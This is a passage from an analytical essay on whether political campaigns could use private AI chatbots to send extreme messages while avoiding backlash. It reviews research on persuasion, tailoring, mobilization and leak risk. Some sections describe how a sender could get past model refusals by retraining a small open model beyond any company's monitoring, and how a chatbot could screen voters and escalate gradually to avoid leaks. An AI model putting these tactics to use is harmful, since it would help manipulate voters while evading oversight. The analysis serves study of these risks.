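Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) tested that explanation in *From Extreme to Mainstream*. In 2018, they offered 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area a dollar each to authorize a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organization. Half expected their decision to remain anonymous, and the other half expected a website to show it to other participants from the area. Beforehand, some had read that Hillary Clinton won Pittsburgh's county in 2016, and others had read that Trump won its metropolitan area, both of which are true.

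| What participants read | Donated anonymously | Donated publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won | 31% | 33% |

Among people who read about Clinton's victory, publicity reduced donations by a third. This is probably the clearest measurement of how much the prospect of backlash restrains people, because the public and anonymous groups differed only in who would find out about their donations. Among people who read about Trump's victory, publicity did not reduce donations. Their anonymous donations were about the same as those of people who read about Clinton, so the news had apparently not made them more hostile to immigrants. But it had raised their estimate of how many Pittsburgh voters would agree with an anti-immigrant statement. They guessed 50% on average, compared with 43% among those who read about Clinton.

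The audience also became more forgiving. Bursztyn and colleagues asked about 1,800 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. The Democrats gave significantly more to a person who had donated publicly in an area that Trump won than to other donors. The researchers think the Democrats suspected that the person was only trying to fit in with the neighbors.

The participants were ordinary people with a dollar at stake, and a candidate has far more to lose. But the experiment shows how quickly the fear of disapproval can change. This complicates the argument about AI, because if backlash has disappeared, a sender gains little by hiding an extreme message. He can say the same thing on television and reach more people. Private messages free senders to be extreme only where backlash still restrains what they say in public. Someone who thinks backlash faded years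 ago has less reason to worry about what chatbots say in private, but perhaps more reason to worry about politics in general.

### Recent evidence on insults and attacks

In recent experiments, people still penalized candidates for some kinds of harsh rhetoric. In *Winning votes and changing minds*, Kollberg (2025) showed about 9,000 people in Britain arguments from fictional candidates whose positions the participants didn't know. Populist arguments, which set good ordinary people against a bad elite, lowered the candidates' ratings on average. In another British experiment, Milazzo and Ryan found that campaign leaflets attacking an opponent's personal traits lowered people's opinion of the candidate who sent them.

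A study described in Northwestern University's *Political retribution doesn't pay* (2025) found that American voters disapproved of politicians who used their office to punish companies for criticizing them, even when the politician came from the voter's own party. These voters were reacting to an abuse of power, though, and people may be more tolerant of extreme messages.

The harm insults do to members of Congress is harder to see. Researchers collected 2.2 million public statements by members who served from January 2023 to January 2025 and used an LLM to separate criticism of policy from personal attacks (*Do political insults pay off?*, plawiuk, 2026). Members who often insulted people received far more media attention but did no better in elections than their colleagues (*Republican lawmakers lead the trend of using insults to chase media attention*, Dolan, 2026). This is evidence against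 an electoral reward, but it is weaker evidence of a penalty, because doing no better doesn't mean they did worse. Members in safe seats may also feel freer to insult people, in which case their results would look respectable even if the insults lost them some votes.

Some voters like a candidate more because others are offended. PsyPost's *Mehmet Oz's provocative rhetoric served as a costly signal, new study suggests* describes an experiment in which people judged candidates by their social media posts. Participants thought candidates who wrote inflammatory posts were less willing to compromise with Democrats, especially when they expected liberals to react badly. This made some candidates seem more trustworthy to conservatives who disliked Democrats. The result supports Foster's argument that making enemies in public can prove a politician's loyalty. It also means that outrage at a message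 can win a candidate votes, so counting only the people who object will overstate how much support the message loses him overall.

### When an outside group makes the attack

A campaign can also avoid backlash without hiding anything if an outside group runs the ad. The political scientists Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky have argued that attack ads by such groups spare the candidate who benefits from them. This makes sense if voters blame whoever's name is on the message. A little-known group has no ratings to lose, but the leaflets that Milazzo and Ryan tested came from a candidate, and they lowered his ratings.

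If an outside group had paid for the Ohio ad about Amy Acton, for example, Vivek Ramaswamy could have said he had nothing to do with it. Reporters would still have asked him to condemn it, so he might have faced some backlash. But many viewers would have had no reason to connect the ad with him.

Outside groups therefore gave campaigns a way to avoid backlash well before LLMs existed, and for attacks they may work about as well as private messages. They are much less useful for extreme promises. A group can call an opponent a liar, but it can't commit a candidate to mass deportation, and voters have little reason to believe it if it tries. A candidate who wants to make that promise without most voters hearing it has to make it himself, in private.

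### The attention that private messages give up

Publicity can encourage harsh messages as well as hurt the people who send them. *Who let the dogs out?* examines 248 House of Representatives races in 2000, 2002 and 2004, using daily records of television ads and 243,343 newspaper articles. To isolate the effect of coverage, the researchers used events that push politics out of the local news, such as storms, major crimes and sports, and differences between the companies that own local newspapers. When coverage of a race rose from nothing to ten articles a day, the chance that a candidate who was advertising would run a negative ad rose from 50% to 67%.

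This seems to contradict García-Jimeno and Yildirim, who found that candidates were more cautious when the press was paying attention, even though the two studies use some of the same sporting distractions. The studies probably measure different kinds of message. Candidates usually want undecided voters to hear their attacks on opponents but not their speeches to core supporters. Newspapers help spread the attacks by repeating negative ads more often than positive ones. *Who let the dogs out?* suggests that candidates may collect damaging material throughout a campaign and save it until reporters are interested. However, its definition of a negative ad includes any ad that criticizes the opponent, even one that compares two tax plans.

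Press attention may restrain extreme promises but encourage attacks. If so, sending messages privately would remove that restraint on promises, but it would also deprive attacks of the coverage that rewards them. A campaign with a damaging story about its opponent would normally want reporters to repeat it, and would have a reason to use a chatbot only if it expected the story to offend more voters than it persuaded.

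Toxic messages can also benefit their senders on social media. *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media* (Motte, 2025) analyzed every tweet by members of Congress from 2017 to 2022 and found that toxic ones attracted considerably more engagement. The increase was smaller for members who were toxic most of the time, perhaps because their toxicity no longer surprised people.

For some politicians, attention may matter more than votes. The political scientist Mia Costa finds that Americans mostly dislike divisive rhetoric and don't reward it, but that it still brings politicians viral posts, cable news appearances and donations (reported in Grossmann 2025, *If we don't like polarizing politicians, why do we get them?*). A member of Congress who wants fame gains nothing from insulting an opponent in a text message that only one person reads. A campaign that mainly wants money loses less by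 sending such messages privately, because its chatbot can ask each angry supporter for a donation.

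## How much persuasion AI adds by tailoring and conversation

A campaign that makes an extreme appeal in private gives up the attention a public appeal would attract, and it still runs some risk of a leak. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many people the private message persuades. Researchers have measured two possible gains fairly well, from tailoring an argument to its recipient and from responding to the recipient's replies. Most of their experiments used moderate arguments for ordinary policies, so the value of making a message extreme is much less clear.

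Good evidence supports the view that the gains are too small to matter. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. In most experiments, a tailored message is barely more persuasive than a good message written for everyone. Conversation helps more, but few people who get a campaign text will have a conversation, and more than half of the effect is gone after a month. If so, a campaign using these methods would risk a scandal to gain only a few votes.

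### Fitting the argument to the person

In 2023, before campaigns had much use for LLMs, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested messages on a sample of people and used machine learning to pick the ones likely to work best on each type of person. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports that this beat sending everyone the same message on some issues but not on others. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that targeting by one attribute worked as well as targeting by several. If so, a campaign gains little from the detailed profiles an LLM could use.

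Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, write 200-word messages on four policy issues. Messages tailored to recipients' real attributes moved attitudes by 4.83 points, compared with 6.20 points for the best untailored message, a difference that could be due to chance. On sanctions against China, tailoring clearly made the messages less persuasive, reducing the effect from 11.94 points to 7.29. Using nine attributes worked no better than using one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have reduced the varied opinions of a group such as Democrats to a single typical view, which could make its messages sound like stereotypes.

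Some people instead received messages written for somebody with different attributes, which moved their attitudes by only 3.12 points, half as much as the best untailored message. A campaign whose voter file is wrong about many people would therefore do better to send everyone the same text.

Argyle and colleagues ran their two experiments in May 2024 with about 3,700 Americans. GPT-4 argued against each person's view on immigration or on whether teachers should bring their politics into the classroom. The generic message, the tailored message and a six-turn conversation each moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the samples were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points. In a fourth approach, based on a therapy technique, GPT-4 asked questions and let people find their own reasons to change. This approach usually worked least well.

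*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, with 76,977 British adults. Some of the models were given a participant's level of agreement with a policy and her explanation of why she held that view. Others were also trained on data that included participants' age, ideology, party and other traits. On average, personal information added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. A campaign chatbot could get the same information by asking a voter what she thinks, so this is the most relevant estimate of how much tailoring an argument adds.

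### Why some experiments found larger gains

Other researchers have reported that tailoring works. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, showed people in Britain ten political ads and measured each person's openness to experience, a personality trait. People rated ads that suited their personality as slightly more persuasive. The effect was smaller for ads that ChatGPT rewrote to suit a personality type than for the original ads. Simchon and colleagues estimated that a typical improvement in the match between ad and personality would persuade another 2,490 people out of 100,000. But they counted anyone who rated an ad above the middle of a persuasiveness scale as persuaded, and didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

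*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) found that people preferred AI-written messages that fitted their ideology and were willing to give more to politicians who used them. A moderate difference in ideology corresponded to a difference of about $2 out of $100. But the study compared liberal messages with conservative ones, and liberals unsurprisingly prefer liberal messages. It did not test whether a tailored message beats a good general one, which is what a campaign would want to know.

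The result that attracted the most attention came from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people held short online debates against GPT-4 or another person, arguing for an assigned side. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and party. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked it. Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than the human.

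The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The estimated advantage is still large, at 49% higher odds, but the plausible range runs from a small disadvantage to more than double the odds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 with personal information can beat a human debater, but only weak evidence that the information was the reason.

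| Study | Tailored message compared with | Outcome | Result of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | The best untailored GPT-4 message | Attitude | 1.4 points worse, possibly chance |
| Argyle and colleagues | A generic GPT-4 message | Attitude | No clear difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Conversations without personal data | Attitude | 0.43 points better |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 debating without personal data | Agreement with opponent | 49% higher odds, possibly chance |
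| Simchon and colleagues | Ads suited to other personalities | How persuasive the ad seemed | Slightly better |
| Matz and colleagues | Messages suited to the other ideology | How persuasive it seemed, and donations | Better, by about $2 in $100 |

Studies of tailoring disagree mostly because they compare tailored messages with different alternatives. A tailored message is easily more persuasive than one that suits somebody else, but rarely more persuasive than one written to appeal to everyone. The studies also measure different outcomes, and people's ratings of a message are only moderately related to whether it changes their attitudes. Whether the message is part of a dialogue seems to matter less, since personal data added little even in the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied. However, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of Salvi's debates, and choosing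 the right argument may matter more when a debater can make only one or two.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in commercial advertising. People liked AI-written ads about as much as human-written ones when both were tailored to personality. When the ads instead used general techniques, such as citing an authority, 59% preferred the AI's version.

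Future systems may have more revealing information about the people they talk to. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot through a virtual reality headset. In some conversations the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, but the researchers didn't tell them this until halfway through the experiment. Over the whole experiment, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations in which it had this data, compared with 26% of the others. Only 24 people took part, and a campaign that sends texts can't measure recipients' pupils, so for now the result raises more concern about headsets and watches than about political texting.

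### Changing the position instead of the argument

All the attitude experiments above held the position fixed. The AI had to win support for sanctions on China, for example, and could change only the reasons it gave. The strategic extremism model involves a different kind of tailoring, in which a party gains by telling a voter that it holds the position she wants.

Promises can have much larger effects than arguments. In Hersh and Schaffner's survey, a Republican who promised to work for religious conservatives gained 23 points among born-again Christians, more than fifty times the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found from tailoring an argument. A real campaign would probably gain much less from a private promise, but the weak results for tailored arguments do not show that tailored promises are weak. If a campaign has something extreme to promise, the promise will probably matter more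 than how well its chatbot tailors the wording to the voter.

### What conversation adds

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with static messages. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. People could stop after two turns, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

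A conversation with GPT-4o moved attitudes 2.9 points (41%) more than a 200-word message by the same model, and one with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points (52%) more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage, though their samples should have been large enough to detect a 3-point one. Newer models may be better at conversation. Many Americans also already had firm views on the two issues Argyle and colleagues chose and had heard the main arguments, so a chatbot had less to add.

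Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models and varied how they were trained and instructed, so their results allow a rough comparison of what makes a chatbot persuasive.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, used with open models | 2.3 |
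| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the recipient | 0.4 |

Post-training is the stage at which developers shape how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text. For their own post-training, the researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore have a persuasive chatbot without relying on a leading AI company.

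The most persuasive chatbots also made the most factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of attitude change. When the researchers told the later version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Telling stories or appealing to a person's moral values was less persuasive than supplying facts.

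### Persuasion and accuracy

The AI models tended to make more errors when they supplied more facts. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were more accurate than not. But for the later version of GPT-4o, that share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use information. They estimate that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in such conversations would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

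The errors are probably a by-product of making so many claims, because one large model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up than when they told it to use facts. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand says in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

People are also less likely to catch such errors in a private conversation. If a chatbot makes 22 claims to one voter and six or seven of them are wrong, only she can notice, and she may have no reason to check.

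### Changing minds about candidates

American voters' views of presidential candidates seem harder to change than their views of policies. Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. As Vargiu and Nai report, the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of that increase remained a month later. Experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland found larger effects, about 10 points among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. The effects also exceeded 10 points in Massachusetts, where the conversations were about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

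The chatbots had more effect on opponents of their candidate than on supporters, and they did better when they talked about policy than about personality. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). This might have made them more resistant than voters who think they are only asking a question.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real campaign advertising. They ran two experiments in 2025 with 19,145 people and seven models. When some of the models argued that unauthorized immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college fees, the share of people who supported the policy was 20.3 percentage points higher than in a control group that watched an unrelated video. A short video of a person making the case raised support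 by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points and an advertisement moved it by 5.9, but the advertising figure came from an earlier experiment and had to be adjusted for differences between the samples.

These effects look much larger than those in the other studies partly because Chen and colleagues counted how many people ended up supporting the chatbot's position, and a small change of mind can be enough to make someone a supporter. They also measured opinions only right after the conversation.

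Advertising effects can be much smaller outside a survey. A video moved support for an immigration policy by 13.5 points, yet ads change votes in real elections by less than one point. Survey participants concentrate because researchers pay them to, they answer straight away, and they hear no reply from the other side. On these two issues, chatbots were about 1.5 and 2.3 times as effective as advertising. If those ratios held in a real election, a conversation would change votes by perhaps 1 or 2 points.

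Chen and colleagues also found that telling a chatbot to persuade with information doesn't always help. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. People tended to change their minds less when a chatbot challenged or rebutted them, and more when it suggested an action, such as calling a state representative. This is only a correlation, and a chatbot may argue more with people who were never going to agree.

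*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. Results varied widely between studies, and the search ended in May 2025, so it missed the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested. A chatbot that can talk with thousands of people at once may not need to be more persuasive than a campaign's volunteers to be useful.

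### Getting supporters to act

Almost all these experiments measured what people thought, but in the strategic extremism model a party gains by getting its own supporters to vote or donate.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested AI persuasion on 14,779 adults in Britain. A chatbot tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty, while a control group talked with an AI about something nonpolitical. The researchers counted only people who finished signing on a separate website, which required their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also led people to give slightly more of a bonus payment to the organization behind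 the petition.

Across models and instructions, how much a chatbot changed people's attitudes was practically unrelated to how much it raised signing. Instructing a chatbot to supply information was among the best ways to change attitudes and the least effective way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine seven techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

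Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. This fits the strategic extremism model well. It also weakens the argument that AI persuasion has too little effect to matter, since a chatbot might change few minds and still get many sympathetic people to act. The poor results for tailored arguments may not apply to turnout, because the experiments behind them mostly measured attitudes.

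However, signing a petition takes a few minutes, while voting can take much longer, and the participants were already at a computer earning money. Effects in real elections appear to be smaller. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no effect on average turnout but affected some groups differently from others. The paper's own finding is that targeted messages meant to keep people from voting probably reduce turnout. This suggests that a campaign could also gain by discouraging its opponent's supporters, as Eldar and Hidir's model predicts.

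### From 100,000 texts to votes

Low response rates make these effects much smaller in practice. At the rates a vendor gave NPR, 5 to 10% of people reply to a campaign's texts, and 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. A campaign that texted 100,000 people would therefore have between 500 and 2,000 long conversations.

The next table assumes that each long conversation is as persuasive as those in the experiments. It also treats a shift of 2.5 points on a 100-point scale as if 2.5% of people had changed their vote. This is a simplification, because many people could shift slightly without changing their vote.

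| Assumed effect | With 500 long conversations | With 2,000 long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate preference, 2.5 points | 13 people | 50 people |
| Candidate preference a month later, one-third of that | 4 people | 17 people |
| View of a policy, 15.9 points (the most persuasive AI) | 80 people | 318 people |
| Signing a petition, 19.7 points | 99 people | 394 people |

On the American figures, the campaign changes at most about 50 votes if people vote right away and 17 if they vote a month later. To change 1,000 votes, it would need to send about 2 million texts on election day or 6 million a month earlier. With an effect of 10 points, like the one on opposition voters in Canada and Poland, 2,000 conversations would change about 200 votes if people voted right away. An advertisement with an effect of only half a percentage point would change 500 votes if 100,000 people watched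 it. In Wisconsin, where fewer than 1% of people replied to Defend Our Courts, the same calculation gives between two and five votes per 100,000 texts.

Low response rates also reduce the gain in the strategic extremism model. In the earlier example, a party that privately told 90% of its supporters exactly what they wanted to hear improved its margin by 3.75% of the electorate. If it could reach only the 0.5% to 2% who had long conversations, the gain would be 0.02% to 0.08%.

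These numbers matter most when a campaign is deciding whether to send something incendiary. If 2,000 conversations win 50 votes, a single leak that loses more than 50 leaves the campaign worse off. The earlier survey experiments showed that voters outside the intended group can react strongly even to a mild promise. A cautious strategist looking only at persuasion would probably keep the chatbot's messages bland.

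The calculation may understate the gain in some cases. People who reply to a candidate's texts are probably more sympathetic than average, so the figures for petitions may be a better guide than the figures for persuasion. An extra 394 supporters at the polls could also decide a close local race. A campaign can also use an LLM to write a different one-way text to each person, which could reach everyone on the list because it doesn't need a reply. But the campaign would have to guess each person's views from its data, and it couldn't test their reaction before saying anything risky.

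Response rates would also matter much less if the sender controlled an AI assistant that people already use, because users start those conversations themselves. Chen and colleagues worry about malicious actors taking over systems that voters trust for political information.

### What making the message extreme would add

None of these experiments compared an extreme message sent privately with the same message sent publicly, so they can't directly test the claim that privacy makes extreme appeals advantageous. Several also kept extreme content out by design. Hackenburg and colleagues removed inappropriate statements from their list of policies by hand, and for their first set of conversations they chose policies with moderate public support. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to be respectful and stick to facts.

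A few results come closer. The meta-analysis includes an experiment with 4,116 people that compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with propaganda written by humans, but it measured how well AI imitates propagandists, not how people respond to extremism in private. Wei and colleagues mention research in which short conversations with an LLM weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. An LLM may not be able to strengthen such beliefs equally well, because it would have fewer true facts to offer in support of a false theory.

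The petition experiments give some reason to doubt that campaigns need anger. One of the eight strategies appealed to people's emotions, and it got fewer signatures than one that helped people plan how and when they would act. All eight strategies worked, and the differences between them were small. If emotional appeals add little, a campaign could mobilize its supporters with practical reminders and avoid the risk of outrage. But an emotional appeal about child poverty is very different from one that attacks immigrants, and people who are hard to mobilize may respond only to the attack.

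Vargiu and Nai also point out that people were most persuadable when the AI was polite and used evidence. This finding is useful to a campaign trying to win over its opponent's voters. But we can infer little from it about voters who already share the campaign's hostility, because the chatbot doesn't need to change their minds.

### Whether models would refuse

A campaign that wants an incendiary chatbot also needs a model that will comply. Models almost never refuse ordinary political work. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots tried to persuade people in every conversation. In the second, they did so in all but one, in which Claude discussed both sides of the question instead of arguing for its assigned side.

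Models respond less predictably to plainly unethical requests. Liu and colleagues, cited by Meguellati and colleagues, found that many popular models refuse such requests inconsistently and sometimes use manipulative tactics. A model must also detect a problem before it can refuse. If a campaign writes in its documents that the candidate will deport a certain number of people, the model has no obvious way to detect that he says something milder on television. Simchon and colleagues noted in 2024 that rewriting an ad for a particular personality type did not break OpenAI's rules.

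A model may accept a harmful instruction but follow it only partly. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open model to use made-up information, the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by only 2.5 percentage points. They didn't report whether the model resisted the instruction or was already making so many mistakes that the instruction changed little.

A determined sender can avoid refusals by downloading a small model and retraining it. Hackenburg and colleagues made one as persuasive as GPT-4o, and it was small enough to run on a laptop. Once a sender has its own copy, no company can block the sender's requests or monitor what the model writes. Refusals are therefore more likely to stop a campaign that uses a commercial chatbot carelessly than a group that sets out to inflame people.

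## Whether private messages stay private

A recipient who objects to a message from a campaign's AI model can publish a screenshot of it, even if no AI company can see what the model writes. The risk of a leak restrains a campaign more when leaks are more likely and more damaging.

### The "47 percent" video

In 2012 someone secretly filmed Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, at a closed fundraiser. He told donors that 47% of voters were "dependent upon government" and thought of themselves as victims. The video came out on September 17, and some on his own side condemned the remarks. The conservative writer William Kristol called them "arrogant and stupid", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mitt Romney 'victim' remarks*. In Gallup's *Voters' Reaction to Romney's "47%" Comments Tilts Negative*, 36% of voters said the remarks made them less likely to vote for him,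 20% more likely, and 43% said they made no difference.

Voting intentions changed much less. In Good Authority's *The myth of Mitt Romney's 47% comment won't die* (2023), the political scientist John Sides explains that he and Lynn Vavreck found Barack Obama leading by about 4 points both on the day of the release and a week later. After two weeks the lead had shrunk by a point or so. But in YouGov's polls, the share of Republicans who were undecided rose from 4% to nearly 12% in those two weeks, then fell to just over 1% after the first debate.

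The statistician Nate Silver estimated a larger effect. In his model, Obama's lead grew from 4.1 to 5.7 points after the video, according to Mother Jones' *Nate Silver* (2012). But he made that estimate before the debate, when the wavering Republicans had not yet returned to Romney. Even on his figures, the video moved the race far less than Gallup's 36% would suggest, probably because many of the people who said they were less likely to vote for Romney would not have voted for him anyway.

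The remarks seem to have had more effect on Romney than on voters. Sides mentions McKay Coppins's biography, which reports that they almost led him to drop out. A leak that changes few votes could therefore still frighten other campaigns.

### How likely a leak is

The expected number of leaks, m, is the number of people who receive a message, multiplied by the share of them who are hostile to it and by the share of hostile recipients who publish it. If people decide independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − e^(−m).

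Suppose a campaign sends an incendiary message to 100,000 people, 2% of them are hostile to it, and each hostile recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing it. The campaign should expect two leaks on average, and the chance of at least one is 86%. If better targeting cuts the hostile share to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%. These inputs are illustrative, and the real publishing rate could be much higher or lower.

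A single screenshot may not be enough to expose a campaign that sends everyone a different message. The last column of the table applies if critics need five similar screenshots to show a pattern. Five is arbitrary, but any threshold above one makes exposure less likely.

| People who get the message | Hostile share | Expected leaks | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
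| 100,000 | 2% | 2 | 86% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| 1.1 million | 2% | 22 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1.1 million | 0.1% | 1.1 | 67% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 0.04 | 4% | Less than 1 in a billion |

The 1.1 million in the table rows is the number of people Defend Our Courts texted in Wisconsin. A campaign that sent an incendiary message to that many people would be very unlikely to keep it secret unless it chose the recipients very carefully.

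The last row describes a campaign that texts 100,000 people but says nothing extreme until it has someone in a long conversation. At the response rates a vendor gave NPR, at most 2,000 people would get that far. The low response rate limits both the votes won and the chance of a leak. By the earlier estimate, those conversations might win 50 votes. With a 4% chance of a leak, the campaign would lose more votes than it gained, on average, only if a leak lost it more than about 1,250 votes.

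This calculation probably understates the risk, partly because people don't decide independently. Once the first leak is in the news, others look through their own phones. In the first row of the table, 2,000 recipients are hostile. If a news story raised the share who publish to one in 100, about 20 more screenshots would follow, easily enough to show a pattern.

Some recipients may also be an opponent's researchers posing as sympathetic voters. They will publish anything damaging, so one of them adds as much risk as 1,000 ordinary objectors. And people who like a message may forward it to friends without meaning to expose anyone.

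Recipients do share campaign texts from AI systems. Someone passed a mild Defend Our Courts message to Wisconsin Public Radio, and people may be quicker to share a message that shocks them.

### When the chatbot asks first

A chatbot that asks for a voter's views before it says anything risky can lower the hostile share further.

Suppose 10,000 people reply to a campaign, and 200 of them would be hostile to its extreme message. Suppose also that the chatbot asks what they think about immigration and drops everyone whose answer sounds unfriendly, which removes 190 of the hostile people and half of the other 9,800. That leaves 10 hostile people among 4,910, so the hostile share falls from 2% to 0.2%. A second question that worked equally well would reduce it to 0.02%, but it would probably work less well, because the hostile people who passed the first question are the hardest to spot.

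The chatbot can also make its messages more extreme gradually and go back to milder ones when a reply sounds uneasy. A person who takes offense early would then have only mild messages to screenshot.

Screening doesn't work against a person who lies about her views. It can also fail with honest people, since a voter who complains about immigration may still be disgusted by open hostility to immigrants. A chatbot might misjudge people like the racially resentful liberals in Wetts and Willer's experiment, who responded less to open racism than to hints of it.

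### Calling the screenshot a fake

A politician can claim that a leaked screenshot is fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested how well such claims work against true reports. The title refers to the benefit a liar gets from public awareness of fakes.

The researchers ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Each participant watched a video of, or read about, embarrassing or insensitive remarks by one of four real politicians, none of whom was still in office or running for it. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation, while others saw no response. The researchers wrote two kinds of denial, one stressing how hard it is to know what is true and the other blaming the politician's opponents.

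When people had only read about the remarks, the false denials raised support for the politician by 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations on average, a moderate effect for one short statement. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The denials raised support even among people from the other party.

The denials had no clear effect against video in three of four tests. The exception was a denial that blamed opponents, in an experiment just after the 2022 elections.

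On this evidence, Romney would have gained little by calling his video a fake. A politician whose chatbot sent an extreme message is in a better position, because anyone can fake a screenshot of a text conversation. But Schiff and colleagues showed people written accounts and transcripts, not screenshots. A screenshot might be more convincing than a transcript, or less convincing now that people are used to AI fakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a denial is believable in proportion to how common people think fakes are, and that this advantage disappears for recordings with a digital signature.

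The denials may work partly by creating doubt and partly because some people like a politician who fights back. In one experiment, they reduced the share of people who believed the politician had made the remarks from 44% to about 35%, but they had no consistent effect on belief in the earlier experiments.

The same researchers also found that fact-checking can eliminate the gain. But a fact-checker would have trouble verifying a private conversation from one screenshot, and would probably need the recipient's phone, the vendor's records or similar messages from other people.

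### Blaming the model

A campaign can instead admit that the message is real and say that the model made a mistake. This is plausible because LLMs do make mistakes and users can get them to say terrible things. A screenshot may leave out the earlier messages in which a user did this, so the excuse will sometimes be true.

Schiff and colleagues didn't test the excuse of blaming the model, but they found that false claims of misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologies. Blaming the model, like apologizing, concedes the facts, so a cynical politician might do better to call the screenshot a fake. But more screenshots could then appear and show that he lied. If he had admitted a mistake instead, a second screenshot would do him less damage, though several similar ones would make the mistake look deliberate.

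A San Francisco case suggests that critics don't readily excuse a politician for what his chatbot writes. In the summer of 2026, Scott Wiener's campaign launched a public chatbot that posed as his opponent, Connie Chan, and gave answers designed to criticize her record. It received more than 5,000 questions in 27 hours, according to Axios' *Scott Wiener's AI chatbot controversy, explained* (2026). Critics said its answers relied on stereotypes, including remarks about the accent and citizenship of Chan, who came from Hong Kong as a teenager. Wiener first defended the chatbot as a "parody", then took it down after Nancy Pelosi and other leading Democrats condemned it.

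We can't tell from the polls how much this hurt him, because his lead had already been shrinking since Pelosi endorsed Chan in May. The chatbot was also public, so critics could question it themselves without a leak.

A simpler defense is to say that an outside group is responsible. When Wisconsin Public Radio asked about the chatbot that was texting voters on Chris Taylor's behalf, a spokesperson for her campaign said they "can't control the activity of outside groups". Those messages were harmless, but a candidate could say the same about an incendiary chatbot. If an outside group really did run it, a screenshot alone wouldn't prove that the candidate was involved.

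### Whether voters punish parties for using AI

A leak might hurt a campaign by revealing that the campaign had used AI deceptively, whatever the message said. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, examined this possibility in three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. They collected the data between April and June 2024, when campaign chatbots were still new.

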